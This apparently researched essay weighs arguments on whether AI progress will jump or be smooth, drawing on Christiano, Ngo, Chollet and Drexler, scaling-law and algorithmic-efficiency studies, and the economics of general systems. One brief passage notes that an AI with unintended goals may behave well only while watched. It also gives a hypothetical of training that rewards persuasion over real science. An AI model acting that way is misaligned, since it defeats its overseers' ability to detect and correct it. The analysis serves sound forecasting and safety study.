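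People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Fit people tend to be better at running, swimming and sit-ups, but they still couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that picks the farthest point each time.

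The speed of takeoff depends partly on whether general intelligence relies on one mechanism or is a bundle of overlapping abilities. If it relies on one mechanism, AI systems could lack general intelligence entirely until somebody finds that mechanism, whereas developers can add to a bundle piece by piece. Chollet's account favours the bundle, but it also weakens another part of Christiano's argument, because Chollet thinks that evolution did optimise for adaptability.

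### Whether selecting for usefulness is enough

Shah's defence of Christiano requires less than the four conditions. He would rather drop words like "trying" and "intelligent" and ask only what a process selects for. Developers keep the more useful AI systems, so if general ability makes a system more useful, they will select for it even without a theory of intelligence.

Shah also finds it odd to expect more jumps from worse optimisers. Better understanding leads to more fundamental insights, and these can cause jumps, as he thinks happened with nuclear weapons. Ngo agrees that people incapable of big breakthroughs would cause fewer jumps, but he worries about capable people who look in the wrong direction.

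Selecting AI systems for usefulness works best if every gain in generality makes them more useful straight away. Christiano expects universality, the ability to keep learning without any fixed limit, to appear early because designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it if it is very helpful. He finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do much better at them than humans.

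In the same essay, however, Christiano said developers could probably already build universal AI systems if they tried. He argued that they didn't because universality wasn't important to performance and the systems would be very slow. If he was right, selecting for usefulness led developers away from universality at that time.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* includes a toy model of how this can happen. An AI system has three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose that the following designs take equal effort to build:

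| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Developers who select for power will build the specialist in the bottom row, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness.

Shah's prediction holds if the field keeps trying generalists. Suppose the scores a generalist can reach for the same effort slowly rise. Once it can score about 13.6 on each scale, it matches the specialist's power of 2,500 and developers begin to switch. The system's weakest ability rises from 5 to 13.6, but usefulness doesn't jump. Ngo's prediction holds if the field has given up on generalists. If nobody tries one until the same effort would yield a score of 20 on each scale, its power is then 8,000, so usefulness more than triples at once.

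The model is based on the assumption that specialists need fewer resources for the power they provide, which may be wrong. A commenter on the post points out that humans learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal that specialised in them. Building a general mind that then specialises may often be the way to get a specialist with the fewest resources.

People can also make the growth of usefulness smoother by doing whatever AI can't. An animal in the wild has to manage everything for itself, as *continuing the takeoffs debate* notes, but an AI system is worth having even if it does only part of a job. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of a job and takes up no human time. Each worker can then produce more by this factor:

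output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Output per worker doubles when AI does 50 per cent of the job and rises tenfold when it does 90 per cent. An AI system with large gaps can therefore become steadily more useful, which supports Shah's view. But the last gaps matter most, because going from 90 to 95 per cent adds about as much output per worker as going from 0 to 90 per cent, and closing the final gap removes the need for the worker.

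### Why developers might repeat evolution's mistake

Ngo doubts that developers will keep finding the improvements they need. They may miss a simple idea because nobody thinks of it, or because mainstream academics dismiss it, as they once dismissed neural networks. He expects Christiano to answer that jumps in progress are rare in other technologies, even in fields that overlooked big ideas for years. Ngo replies that AI differs from most technologies because most of the design happens through training, and people contribute only at a high level.

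This makes computing power important. If insight and computing power are substitutes, each can do the other's work. An idea that saves 16 units of computing is valuable to a laboratory with 16 units and hardly matters to one with 10,000, so growth in computing power smooths out the effect of irregular insights. If the two are complements, an idea is worth more when there is more computing power to use with it. Suppose that performance under the old method is the fourth root of computing power, and that a new idea changes this to the square root:

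| Computing power | Old method | New method | Gain from the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 times |

Performance doubles if a field finds the idea early and jumps tenfold if the field finds it late. Ngo's best guess in 2020 was that the two were substitutes when programs relied heavily on subject-specific knowledge. He thought they had plausibly become complements as researchers turned to methods that make better use of computing power, but he was very uncertain.

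AI developers also can't say what most of the settings in a neural network do, or what training achieves when it changes them, whereas a bridge engineer knows what every beam is for. Ngo thinks this makes developers more likely to miss an important idea, because their intuitions have little connection with the details that make a network work.

Part of Shah's argument still holds. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics, because they could see which cows gave more milk. This kind of selection works when a slightly better version is already available, but not when the next improvement needs a kind of design that nobody has thought of building.

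Even developers who know exactly which ability they want may end up training a different one, which Ngo calls capabilities misspecification. They may find it hard to give good feedback, set up suitable practice tasks or make several AI systems interact in the right way. For example, a company that wants an AI scientist might reward the system whenever reviewers like its reports. The system could then become a persuasive writer long before it learned to design a good experiment. Training would have selected for the wrong ability, as evolution did, even though the company was aiming at science.

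Christiano expects such failures in single models but not across the field. Ngo answers that alignment problems, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, have also been isolated so far. Many people still expect them to become more serious as AI systems become more sophisticated, and Ngo expects the same of capabilities misspecification.

The comparison is imperfect because a system with the wrong goals may behave well while people are watching, whereas a system that lacks a wanted ability usually fails when somebody tries to use it. The company can see that its AI scientist proposes bad experiments, discard it and change the training. In evolution, nobody was checking the results and changing what was selected for. Misspecification should therefore slow developers down more often than it leads to a jump in ability. The exception is an ability that makes many others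 possible, because a better way to train it could produce all of them together.

### Selecting through a proxy

Developers can't judge usefulness every time they make a decision. Christiano's argument seems to depend heavily on developers optimising for intelligence directly, but AI researchers have mostly relied on narrow proxies, such as skill at one game. They may have nothing better until somebody develops a much better theory of intelligence.

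Shah could reply that developers only need to select for usefulness, and that customers will tell them when a system isn't useful. But this feedback comes only after a release. A laboratory might test a hundred small changes in a month, keep the ones that raise a benchmark score and release a product twice a year. It would discard a change that made the product more general but lowered the score, so customers would never get to try it.

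A poor proxy can still produce steady progress. Suppose the laboratory's changes affect the benchmark score and general ability by similar amounts on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two effects. If the relationship is linear, choosing changes by their score improves general ability about 30 per cent as fast as choosing them by general ability. Switching to a benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 would triple the rate of progress, but it would not cause a sudden jump in general ability.

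The correlation may not last, however. Chollet observes that when people optimise for one score, they often sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. For example, the models that win machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. Adding more tests to a benchmark doesn't fully solve this if developers know all the tasks beforehand, because they can prepare the system for each one.

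The use of proxies is therefore a good reason to doubt that developers optimise efficiently for general intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect a jump. A jump would occur only if relying on the proxy kept developers from pursuing some powerful change until they could suddenly exploit it on a large scale.

### GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, to predict text. The model could also do many other things, such as write a working app from a short description, although OpenAI had built in nothing specifically for writing apps.

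Training optimised only the predictions. A standard measure of the error on each word, or piece of a word, is:

error in bits = −log₂(probability that the model gave to the word that came next)

If the model gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, the error is 2 bits, and at one half it is 1 bit. This error turned out to be a good proxy for generality because text covers so many subjects. A model has to learn something about cooking, law and programming to predict recipes, legal letters and computer code well.

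But the average error is a poor guide to any particular ability. Suppose one word in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it assigns to correct answers from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. Its error on those words falls by about 6.5 bits, but its average error over all words falls by only 0.0065 bits, or about 0.2 per cent if the average was 3 bits. Arithmetic could appear quite suddenly without a visible change in the average error that developers were watching.

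Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as an attempt to optimise for generality, while Ngo describes it as training on an easily measured task in the hope that the skills would generalise. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky is describing the project's aim and Ngo is describing the training. On Yudkowsky's description, developers had noticed the value of generality, were spending money on it, and had found a method that worked. Performance on the training task was only a partly adequate measure, because it tracked broad improvement but did not show which abilities would appear or when. Yudkowsky remarks that many abilities seemed to appear at once between GPT-2, the previous model, and GPT-3.

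In 2021 Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow", because the model could handle a wide variety of problems in text but lacked the depth of even a chimpanzee's intelligence. He thought training had stored a vast number of shallow patterns.

Even so, GPT-3 lends some support to Christiano's view, since training on a simple target produced broad ability without anyone specifying each skill. Ngo grants that language may be the key ingredient of general intelligence, in which case capabilities misspecification would matter much less. He wasn't convinced in 2020, partly because he expected language models to run short of data relatively soon.

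### AlphaZero

DeepMind optimised AlphaZero, which it developed in 2017, to win games. The program learned by playing against itself. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that had learned chess could not play Go.

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. For AlphaZero, the training method is the intelligent system, and each finished network is a skill program. Only the method was general, and its range was narrow. As of 2019, Chollet knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. Its successor, MuZero, also learned Atari games, but Yudkowsky considered its generality as shallow as GPT-3's.

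DeepMind had both the interest and the money to pursue general AI, but Chollet argues that laboratories measured the wrong thing. He says they presented game-playing projects as steps towards general intelligence and judged them by matches against top human players, which don't test how well a system handles something new. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

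Self-play gives a program almost unlimited practice, so a high win rate shows little about how efficiently it learns. A better test of generality would give the program a game that its developers had never seen and count how many practice games it needed to play well. By that standard, the third condition failed for AlphaZero. The failure mostly meant that a great deal of effort went into something other than general intelligence. It did not create the potential for a sudden jump in general intelligence, because better play at Go did not produce a general system that needed only more hardware.

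AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, is a bigger problem for Christiano. Yudkowsky notes that it added little new technology but broke the trend in Go performance. Its developers were optimising directly for skill at Go, which they could measure precisely by counting wins. Greater spending may explain part of the break, because no company like DeepMind had backed earlier Go programs. If so, progress still jumped when funding increased, even though people had long known what they wanted and how to measure it.

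## How long AI research has overlooked general methods

AI researchers have overlooked simple, powerful methods several times. Each case gives some idea of how long such a method can go unused and how much the field gains from adopting it.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. In the earliest versions, called perceptrons, only one layer of connections could learn. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network can't tell whether an odd or an even number of its inputs are switched on, unless some unit receives every input. They also suspected that adding layers would not help much. Most of the field was working on symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules into a program by hand. *AI Generations* (2025) dates the strong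 emphasis on that approach to the 1960s and 1970s.

Extra layers do remove the limitation. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error so that a network can adjust all its layers. Another 26 years passed before Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network called AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs identify objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Neural networks soon became the dominant method in image recognition, and within a few years in machine translation too.

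Ngo cites the dismissal of neural networks as an example of a large oversight, but for most of those 43 years researchers could not have trained a network like AlexNet. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. A researcher who had the right idea in 1975 could have trained only a very small network. *AI Generations* notes that the success of 2012 also depended on decades of earlier work on algorithms. The ImageNet photographs appeared in 2009, and graphics cards became easy to program for general purposes only in 2007. Researchers therefore had the means to train such a network but mostly ignored it for closer to five years than forty.

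The jump was correspondingly modest. AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the previous two years of contest results and found no discontinuity of more than ten years. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 10.5 points:

size of discontinuity = (10.5 ÷ 2.4) − 1 ≈ 3.4 years

Two earlier results are very little to base a trend on, so this figure is rough.

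### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, argued that researchers had kept making the same mistake over 70 years of AI. He wrote that they built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying to do, but that general methods that could use more computing power did better in the long run. He meant search, which is trying many possibilities, and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

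Sutton argues that researchers overlook general methods because they work as though their computing power were fixed. This can be sensible for an individual researcher. Suppose hand-written rules improve a program as much as ten times more computing would, and the computing available for a given price doubles every 18 months. A general method would then take five years to catch up. A researcher with a three-year grant should write the rules, even though the field as a whole would gain from work on the general method.

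However, the neglected methods were publicly known, and a minority of researchers kept working on search and learning and could try them again whenever hardware improved. One such group is enough to prevent a large overhang if it has enough hardware. The bitter lesson therefore shows that a field can put most of its effort into the wrong methods for decades, but not that nobody will try the right ones.

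The next lesson was about how much a bigger model is worth. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, its training data and the computing used to train it increase. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. For computing, the relationship was roughly:

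error ∝ (computing)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017, so the main idea was available for about two years before a leading laboratory acted on it on a large scale. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable settings in a network. GPT-2, from early 2019, had 1.5 billion. The scaling laws gave developers a reason to spend more but did not make training more efficient, so their gain can't be stated as a saving in computing.

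### Models with too little training data

Kaplan and McCandlish's team also advised developers on how to divide their computing between a larger model and more text. For ten times the computing, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger but only about 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

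They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters against Gopher's 280 billion, but it learned from more than four times as much text. It did better on most tests and took less computing to run.

The mistake lasted about two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work traced it to the small size of the original experiments, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two recipes perform almost equally well at the scale of those experiments and diverge only in larger runs, so the error was hardest to detect in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, the correction reduced the computing needed for a given result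 by a factor of 3.7. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the earlier recipe, which is unclear for many models.

### Step-by-step reasoning

For some time after GPT-3 appeared, people mostly asked language models for an answer straight away, without having them write out the intermediate steps as a person usually would when multiplying 37 by 48. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a few worked solutions and the model then writes out its own steps. This raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18 to 57 per cent without any further training. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got large improvements by adding only the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

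Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a very simple change, but it went largely unused for about 20 months after GPT-3 appeared. It could not have helped much before GPT-3, because earlier models were too small. Wei's team found that it worked only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

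Another 32 months passed before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model was trained by reward to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 per cent on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while its earlier model GPT-4o scored 12 per cent. Part of the delay may have been unavoidable, because a reward can reinforce good reasoning only if the model already finds some correct solutions.

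The improvement looks like a sharp break on that exam, but much smaller on a broad measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On that scale, a straight line drawn through the best models up to the start of September 2024 would have given slightly too low a prediction for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model, so the new method probably explains the difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models also cost much more to run.

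### How often other technologies jump

Four cases from one field can't show how often a neglected idea leads to a jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps in other technologies, from bridges to penicillin. Its researchers collected inventions that people had suggested as sudden breakthroughs, chose measures with historical data, and compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out.

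An investigation of 38 trends in 21 case studies found 88 discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were worth a century or more. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, and ten events produced all 14. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, advanced message speed by about 2,000 years. Particle accelerators showed no jump of more than ten years on any of three performance measures.

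About a third of the trends contained a large and robust discontinuity. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

The kind of measure made a big difference. AI Impacts separated features, such as a ship's size, from measures close to the purpose of the whole effort, such as how well a treatment cures syphilis. The table compares features of products and of basic technology with measures of how well a product does its job.

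| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of at least 10 years | Discontinuities of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |

This pattern supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are mainly trying to improve. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, though, and record-breaking towers complicate the pattern, since their builders are certainly trying to make them tall.

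AI Impacts also considers whether intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, so that finding it would bring most of the gain at once. It replies that people have invented many simple things before and that large jumps have still been rare. Anyone who expects a jump for this reason needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions.

Ngo objects that most of these technologies are poor comparisons for AI, because the computing power behind AI grows exponentially and the builders of bridges and ships had no resource that grew like this. He suggests looking at fields that also depend on a rapidly improving resource, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing, which has become much cheaper.

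Some evidence already meets this condition. Chess ratings stayed below the ten-year mark even though the programs' hardware improved exponentially. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that her estimates probably overstated the pace, since people notice fast-moving problems more and good measures may speed up progress. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go a few years later, which shows that sudden jumps can still happen in such fields.

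### How a delay turns into a jump

Each year of delay makes the eventual jump larger if ideas and computing are complements, as Ngo guessed they had become in AI, and smaller if they are substitutes.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Let the gain from an idea be the factor by which users of the old method would have to increase their computing to match the new one. Suppose that this gain grows as computing to the power 0.2 and that computing grows fivefold a year. In four years computing grows 5⁴ = 625 times, so a four-year delay makes the gain larger by this factor:

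625^0.2 ≈ 3.6

To convert this into years of progress, we can ask how long the old method would have taken to make up the difference through growth in computing alone:

extra years = log(3.6) ÷ log(5) ≈ 0.8

Multiplying the exponent by the delay gives the same answer, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The extra jump, counted in years, depends only on these two numbers because the growth rate of computing cancels out. If computing grew tenfold a year, the late idea would bring a bigger gain, but each ordinary year would also bring more progress.

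| Exponent | Change in the gain after a four-year delay | Extra years of progress | Delay needed to add ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (substitutes) | 0.28 times | −0.8 | Never |
| 0 | No change | 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.9 times | 0.4 | 100 years |
| 0.2 | 3.6 times | 0.8 | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 2 | 20 years |
| 1 | 625 times | 4 | 10 years |

These figures cover only the effect of the delay. An idea that would have been equivalent to ten times more computing at the start adds another 1.4 years, so with an exponent of 0.2 and a four-year delay, the whole jump is about 2.2 years. But past progress also came from better algorithms. If those were equivalent to another threefold increase in computing each year, the old trend was steeper, and the delay accounts for about 0.5 years of the jump instead of 0.8.

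The two recent corrections look small on this scale. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the computing that goes into notable models. At that rate, the 3.7-fold gain from correcting the balance of text and model size equals about 11 months of growth in computing, and the tenfold gain from reasoning equals about 20 months.

Ngo's objection is right about the absolute size of a jump but makes less difference when the jump is measured in years of progress. Which measure matters depends on the question. AI Impacts counts in years to compare different technologies, but a year of AI progress contains far more change than a year of progress in bridge building. A two-year jump in AI would be like a 25-fold increase in computing overnight, and it could overwhelm people's preparations even though AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

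### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Researchers therefore need to know the exponent, but most estimates of algorithmic progress can't reveal it, because they assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computing doesn't explain, much as economists estimate gains in productivity (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

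To find out which ideas the gains had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as how the parameters are adjusted or how the network represents word order. Most changes saved less than half of the computing. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to a newer type of network, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

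An earlier study led by Anson Ho estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Small improvements fell far short of this, so Gundlach's team looked for ideas that help more at larger scales. The most important was the Transformer, a type of network introduced by Google researchers in 2017 that relates all the words in a passage to one another. It replaced the LSTM, which reads words in sequence and carries a memory forward. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the models improved. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 models gives an advantage of about 77 times.

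The team accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes, the early Transformer and the better balance between text and model size. At the smallest scales, progress since 2012 may amount to a gain of only about 20 times. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. It also depends on how well the team tuned the LSTMs.

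Gundlach's team find that the advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year along the historical path of computing, which itself grows 4.1 times a year. This gives the exponent:

log(1.63) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 0.35

The team measures how much computing the new method saves when it matches the old one. To measure the size of a jump, we need to know how much more computing the old method would need to match the new one. This number is larger because the old method gains less from each increase in computing. The exponent for this measure is 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.54.

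The Transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 equals about three years of growth in computing on the team's measure and nearly five on the other. If researchers had overlooked it until 2023, the six-year delay would have added an estimated three years (0.54 × 6). With the higher figure, the total is about eight years, just below AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Discovering the most important idea of the period that late would have been a severe shock to the field, but a much smaller break than the great jumps in other technologies.

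Researchers adopted the Transformer early and then made it larger, so most of its gain came gradually as computing power grew. This made the trend steeper without causing a sudden jump.

This also explains why algorithmic progress can appear steady while new ideas are rare. A series of ever-larger Transformers with an unchanged design seems to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but shows no gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The smooth curves in older estimates are therefore weak evidence that researchers keep finding improvements at a steady rate.

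Recent estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Ho and Denain's team estimated it at about six times, using their combined scale of benchmarks. They inferred how much capability depends on computing power from three families of Meta's Llama models, but the results differed so much between families that the plausible range runs from no gain to 50 times. They assumed that the gain was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

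| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given result |
|---|---|
| Study led by Anson Ho, 2024 (initial training only) | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50 |

Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimated tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model, taken from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and a few ideas that help more at larger scales.

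Better data might account for more of the progress in AI models than any idea about network design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the improvements in models since GPT-2 with the improvements in training text. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could use far larger collections and train programs to pick out the most useful text. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If that is even roughly right, much of the progress came from collecting and filtering text, which can improve gradually and leaves less to gain from a single discovery.

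The strongest reason to expect long oversights in future is that complementary ideas are hard to recognise in small experiments. Suppose that an idea's gain grows as computing to the power 0.35 and is worth ten times more computing in a full-sized run. In a trial run that uses a thousandth of the computing, the gain is:

10 × (1 ÷ 1,000)^0.35 ≈ 0.9

Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may lower performance at small scales and raise it at large ones. If such an algorithm looks slightly worse than the old one in a small test, a careful laboratory would drop it. Developers can guard against this mistake by testing at several scales and checking whether the gap is closing, but each extra test costs money.

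Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, thinks the field has explored less in recent years. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that he expected another age of research from 2026. If researchers neglected an idea whose benefit depended on scale as much as the Transformer's during those five years of scaling, the delay would add about 2.7 years of progress to its eventual gain. The correction to training data and the turn to step-by-step reasoning both happened in the same five years, so the search for better methods may have slowed but did not stop.

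## Incentives to build general rather than specialised systems

How hard developers look for general methods depends partly on whether general systems pay. A company that wants AI for several tasks can build a separate system for each, or it can build one general system and adapt it to each task. Suppose there are *N* tasks, each separate system costs *c*, the general system has a fixed cost of *F*, and adapting it costs *a* per task. The separate systems cost *Nc* altogether and the general one costs *F* + *Na*, so the general one is cheaper when:

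*F* < *N*(*c* − *a*)

For example, suppose building a separate system for each task costs $2 million, while building a general system costs $60 million and adapting it to each task costs $0.5 million. The general system saves $1.5 million per task, so it breaks even at 40 tasks.

| Tasks | Separate systems | One general system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 million | $65 million |
| 40 | $80 million | $80 million |
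| 100 | $200 million | $110 million |
| 1,000 | $2,000 million | $560 million |

A hospital with ten tasks should buy ten separate systems, but a supplier whose customers have a thousand different tasks between them should build the general system and charge each customer a share of the fixed cost, *F*. Few suppliers can afford this when *F* is very large. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that high fixed costs could leave only a few leading AI projects even if progress is continuous.

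*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post on the economics of general models, gives an extreme example. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. But suppose general intelligence costs $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task still costs $1 trillion, while ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The world would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

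This complicates Christiano's argument, because developers in the example know exactly what generality is worth and the economy still changes abruptly. The post qualifies the example by noting that generality comes in degrees, as the series from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shows. It estimates that training compute must grow by five to ten orders of magnitude between a model that can automate a few valuable tasks and one that can automate nearly everything. At the growth rate of 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues use, this would take between 8 and 16 years, and better algorithms would shorten it. If the gap is only five orders of magnitude, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's output test, according to the post, even with no break in the trend of AI ability.

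### What the formula leaves out

A general system usually costs more to run, because a large model does more computing for each answer. If it costs *d* more per request and each task brings *V* requests over the system's life, the condition becomes:

*F* < *N*(*c* − *a* − *Vd*)

If the general system costs half a cent more per request and each task involves 100 million requests, the saving in the earlier example falls from $1.5 million to $1 million per task, and the system needs 60 tasks to pay for itself. At 300 million requests per task, there is no saving and the system never pays for itself. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* treats running cost as the main reason to specialise. A chief executive's job may need all the generality available, but translation probably needs much less, so it makes sense to shrink a translation model as far as quality allows.

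Reliability can also change which system costs less. Suppose a general system mishandles 2 per cent of insurance claims and a specialised one mishandles 1 per cent. Over 20 million claims, the general system makes 200,000 more mistakes. At $10 each, those mistakes cost $2 million, which is more than the general system saved. But the general system could also make fewer mistakes, since broad knowledge helps with unusual claims that the designers of a specialised system didn't foresee.

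A general system has an advantage if learning one task makes the next cheaper to add. But makers of specialised systems can lower *c* by reusing parts, such as a vision component that works in both cars and warehouses. The formula also assumes that the buyer knows all the tasks beforehand. Most companies don't know what they will want to automate in three years, which makes a system that can take on tasks they didn't plan for more valuable.

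### The case for many specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called the practical incentives to build AGI agents "surprisingly weak". He proposed an alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many systems each perform a task and together cover every task.

Drexler argues that buyers value AI systems for performing particular tasks, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every possible skill. Buyers also want new services, but developing a service is itself a task that AI can increasingly perform, so the whole collection of services can be fully general even though no single service is. Engineers already build broad systems from specialised components. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for vision, planning and speech, and its makers can test each one and reuse it elsewhere.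 Drexler also expects stronger optimisation to make components narrower, because computing spent on irrelevant subjects is wasted.

Drexler mainly objected to the idea of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He objected less to broad knowledge. He thought somebody would probably build AGI anyway, unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar expectation from the history of tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he says that most of the value of tools lies in the many specific ones and relatively little in the most general. He finds this pattern in what people learn at school and at work, in what companies learn and in the advantages that nations have over one another. He expects intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. He sees a similar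 pattern in innovation, where the best locomotives improved mostly by small steps and the most cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations.

*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's response to Drexler, adds a comparison with companies. Firms tend to do work themselves only when it needs close coordination with their central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and they buy the rest, contrary to Marx's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. By analogy, AI services should stay separate unless combining them saves a lot.

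Hanson's critics think that general systems will overtake specialised ones. Hanson quotes Shah, who observed that in computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems assembled from parts. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing, but thought a single AGI agent would later outperform them at most tasks. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) likewise argues that one system would be more efficient if many services need similar faculties.

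If Drexler and Hanson were right, automation would spread gradually from task to task. Shah's sequence is a bigger problem for the view that progress will be smooth, because developers might turn to general systems only after years of growth in computing power. Avoiding a jump in capabilities requires somebody to build general systems while they are still mediocre.

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but that a single language technology turned out to provide translation, summaries, computer code and medical answers. He thinks the services model still fits because companies adapt general models to particular jobs, which he sums up as "Generality facilitates specialization". He conceded that general agents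 now looked easier to build than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable.

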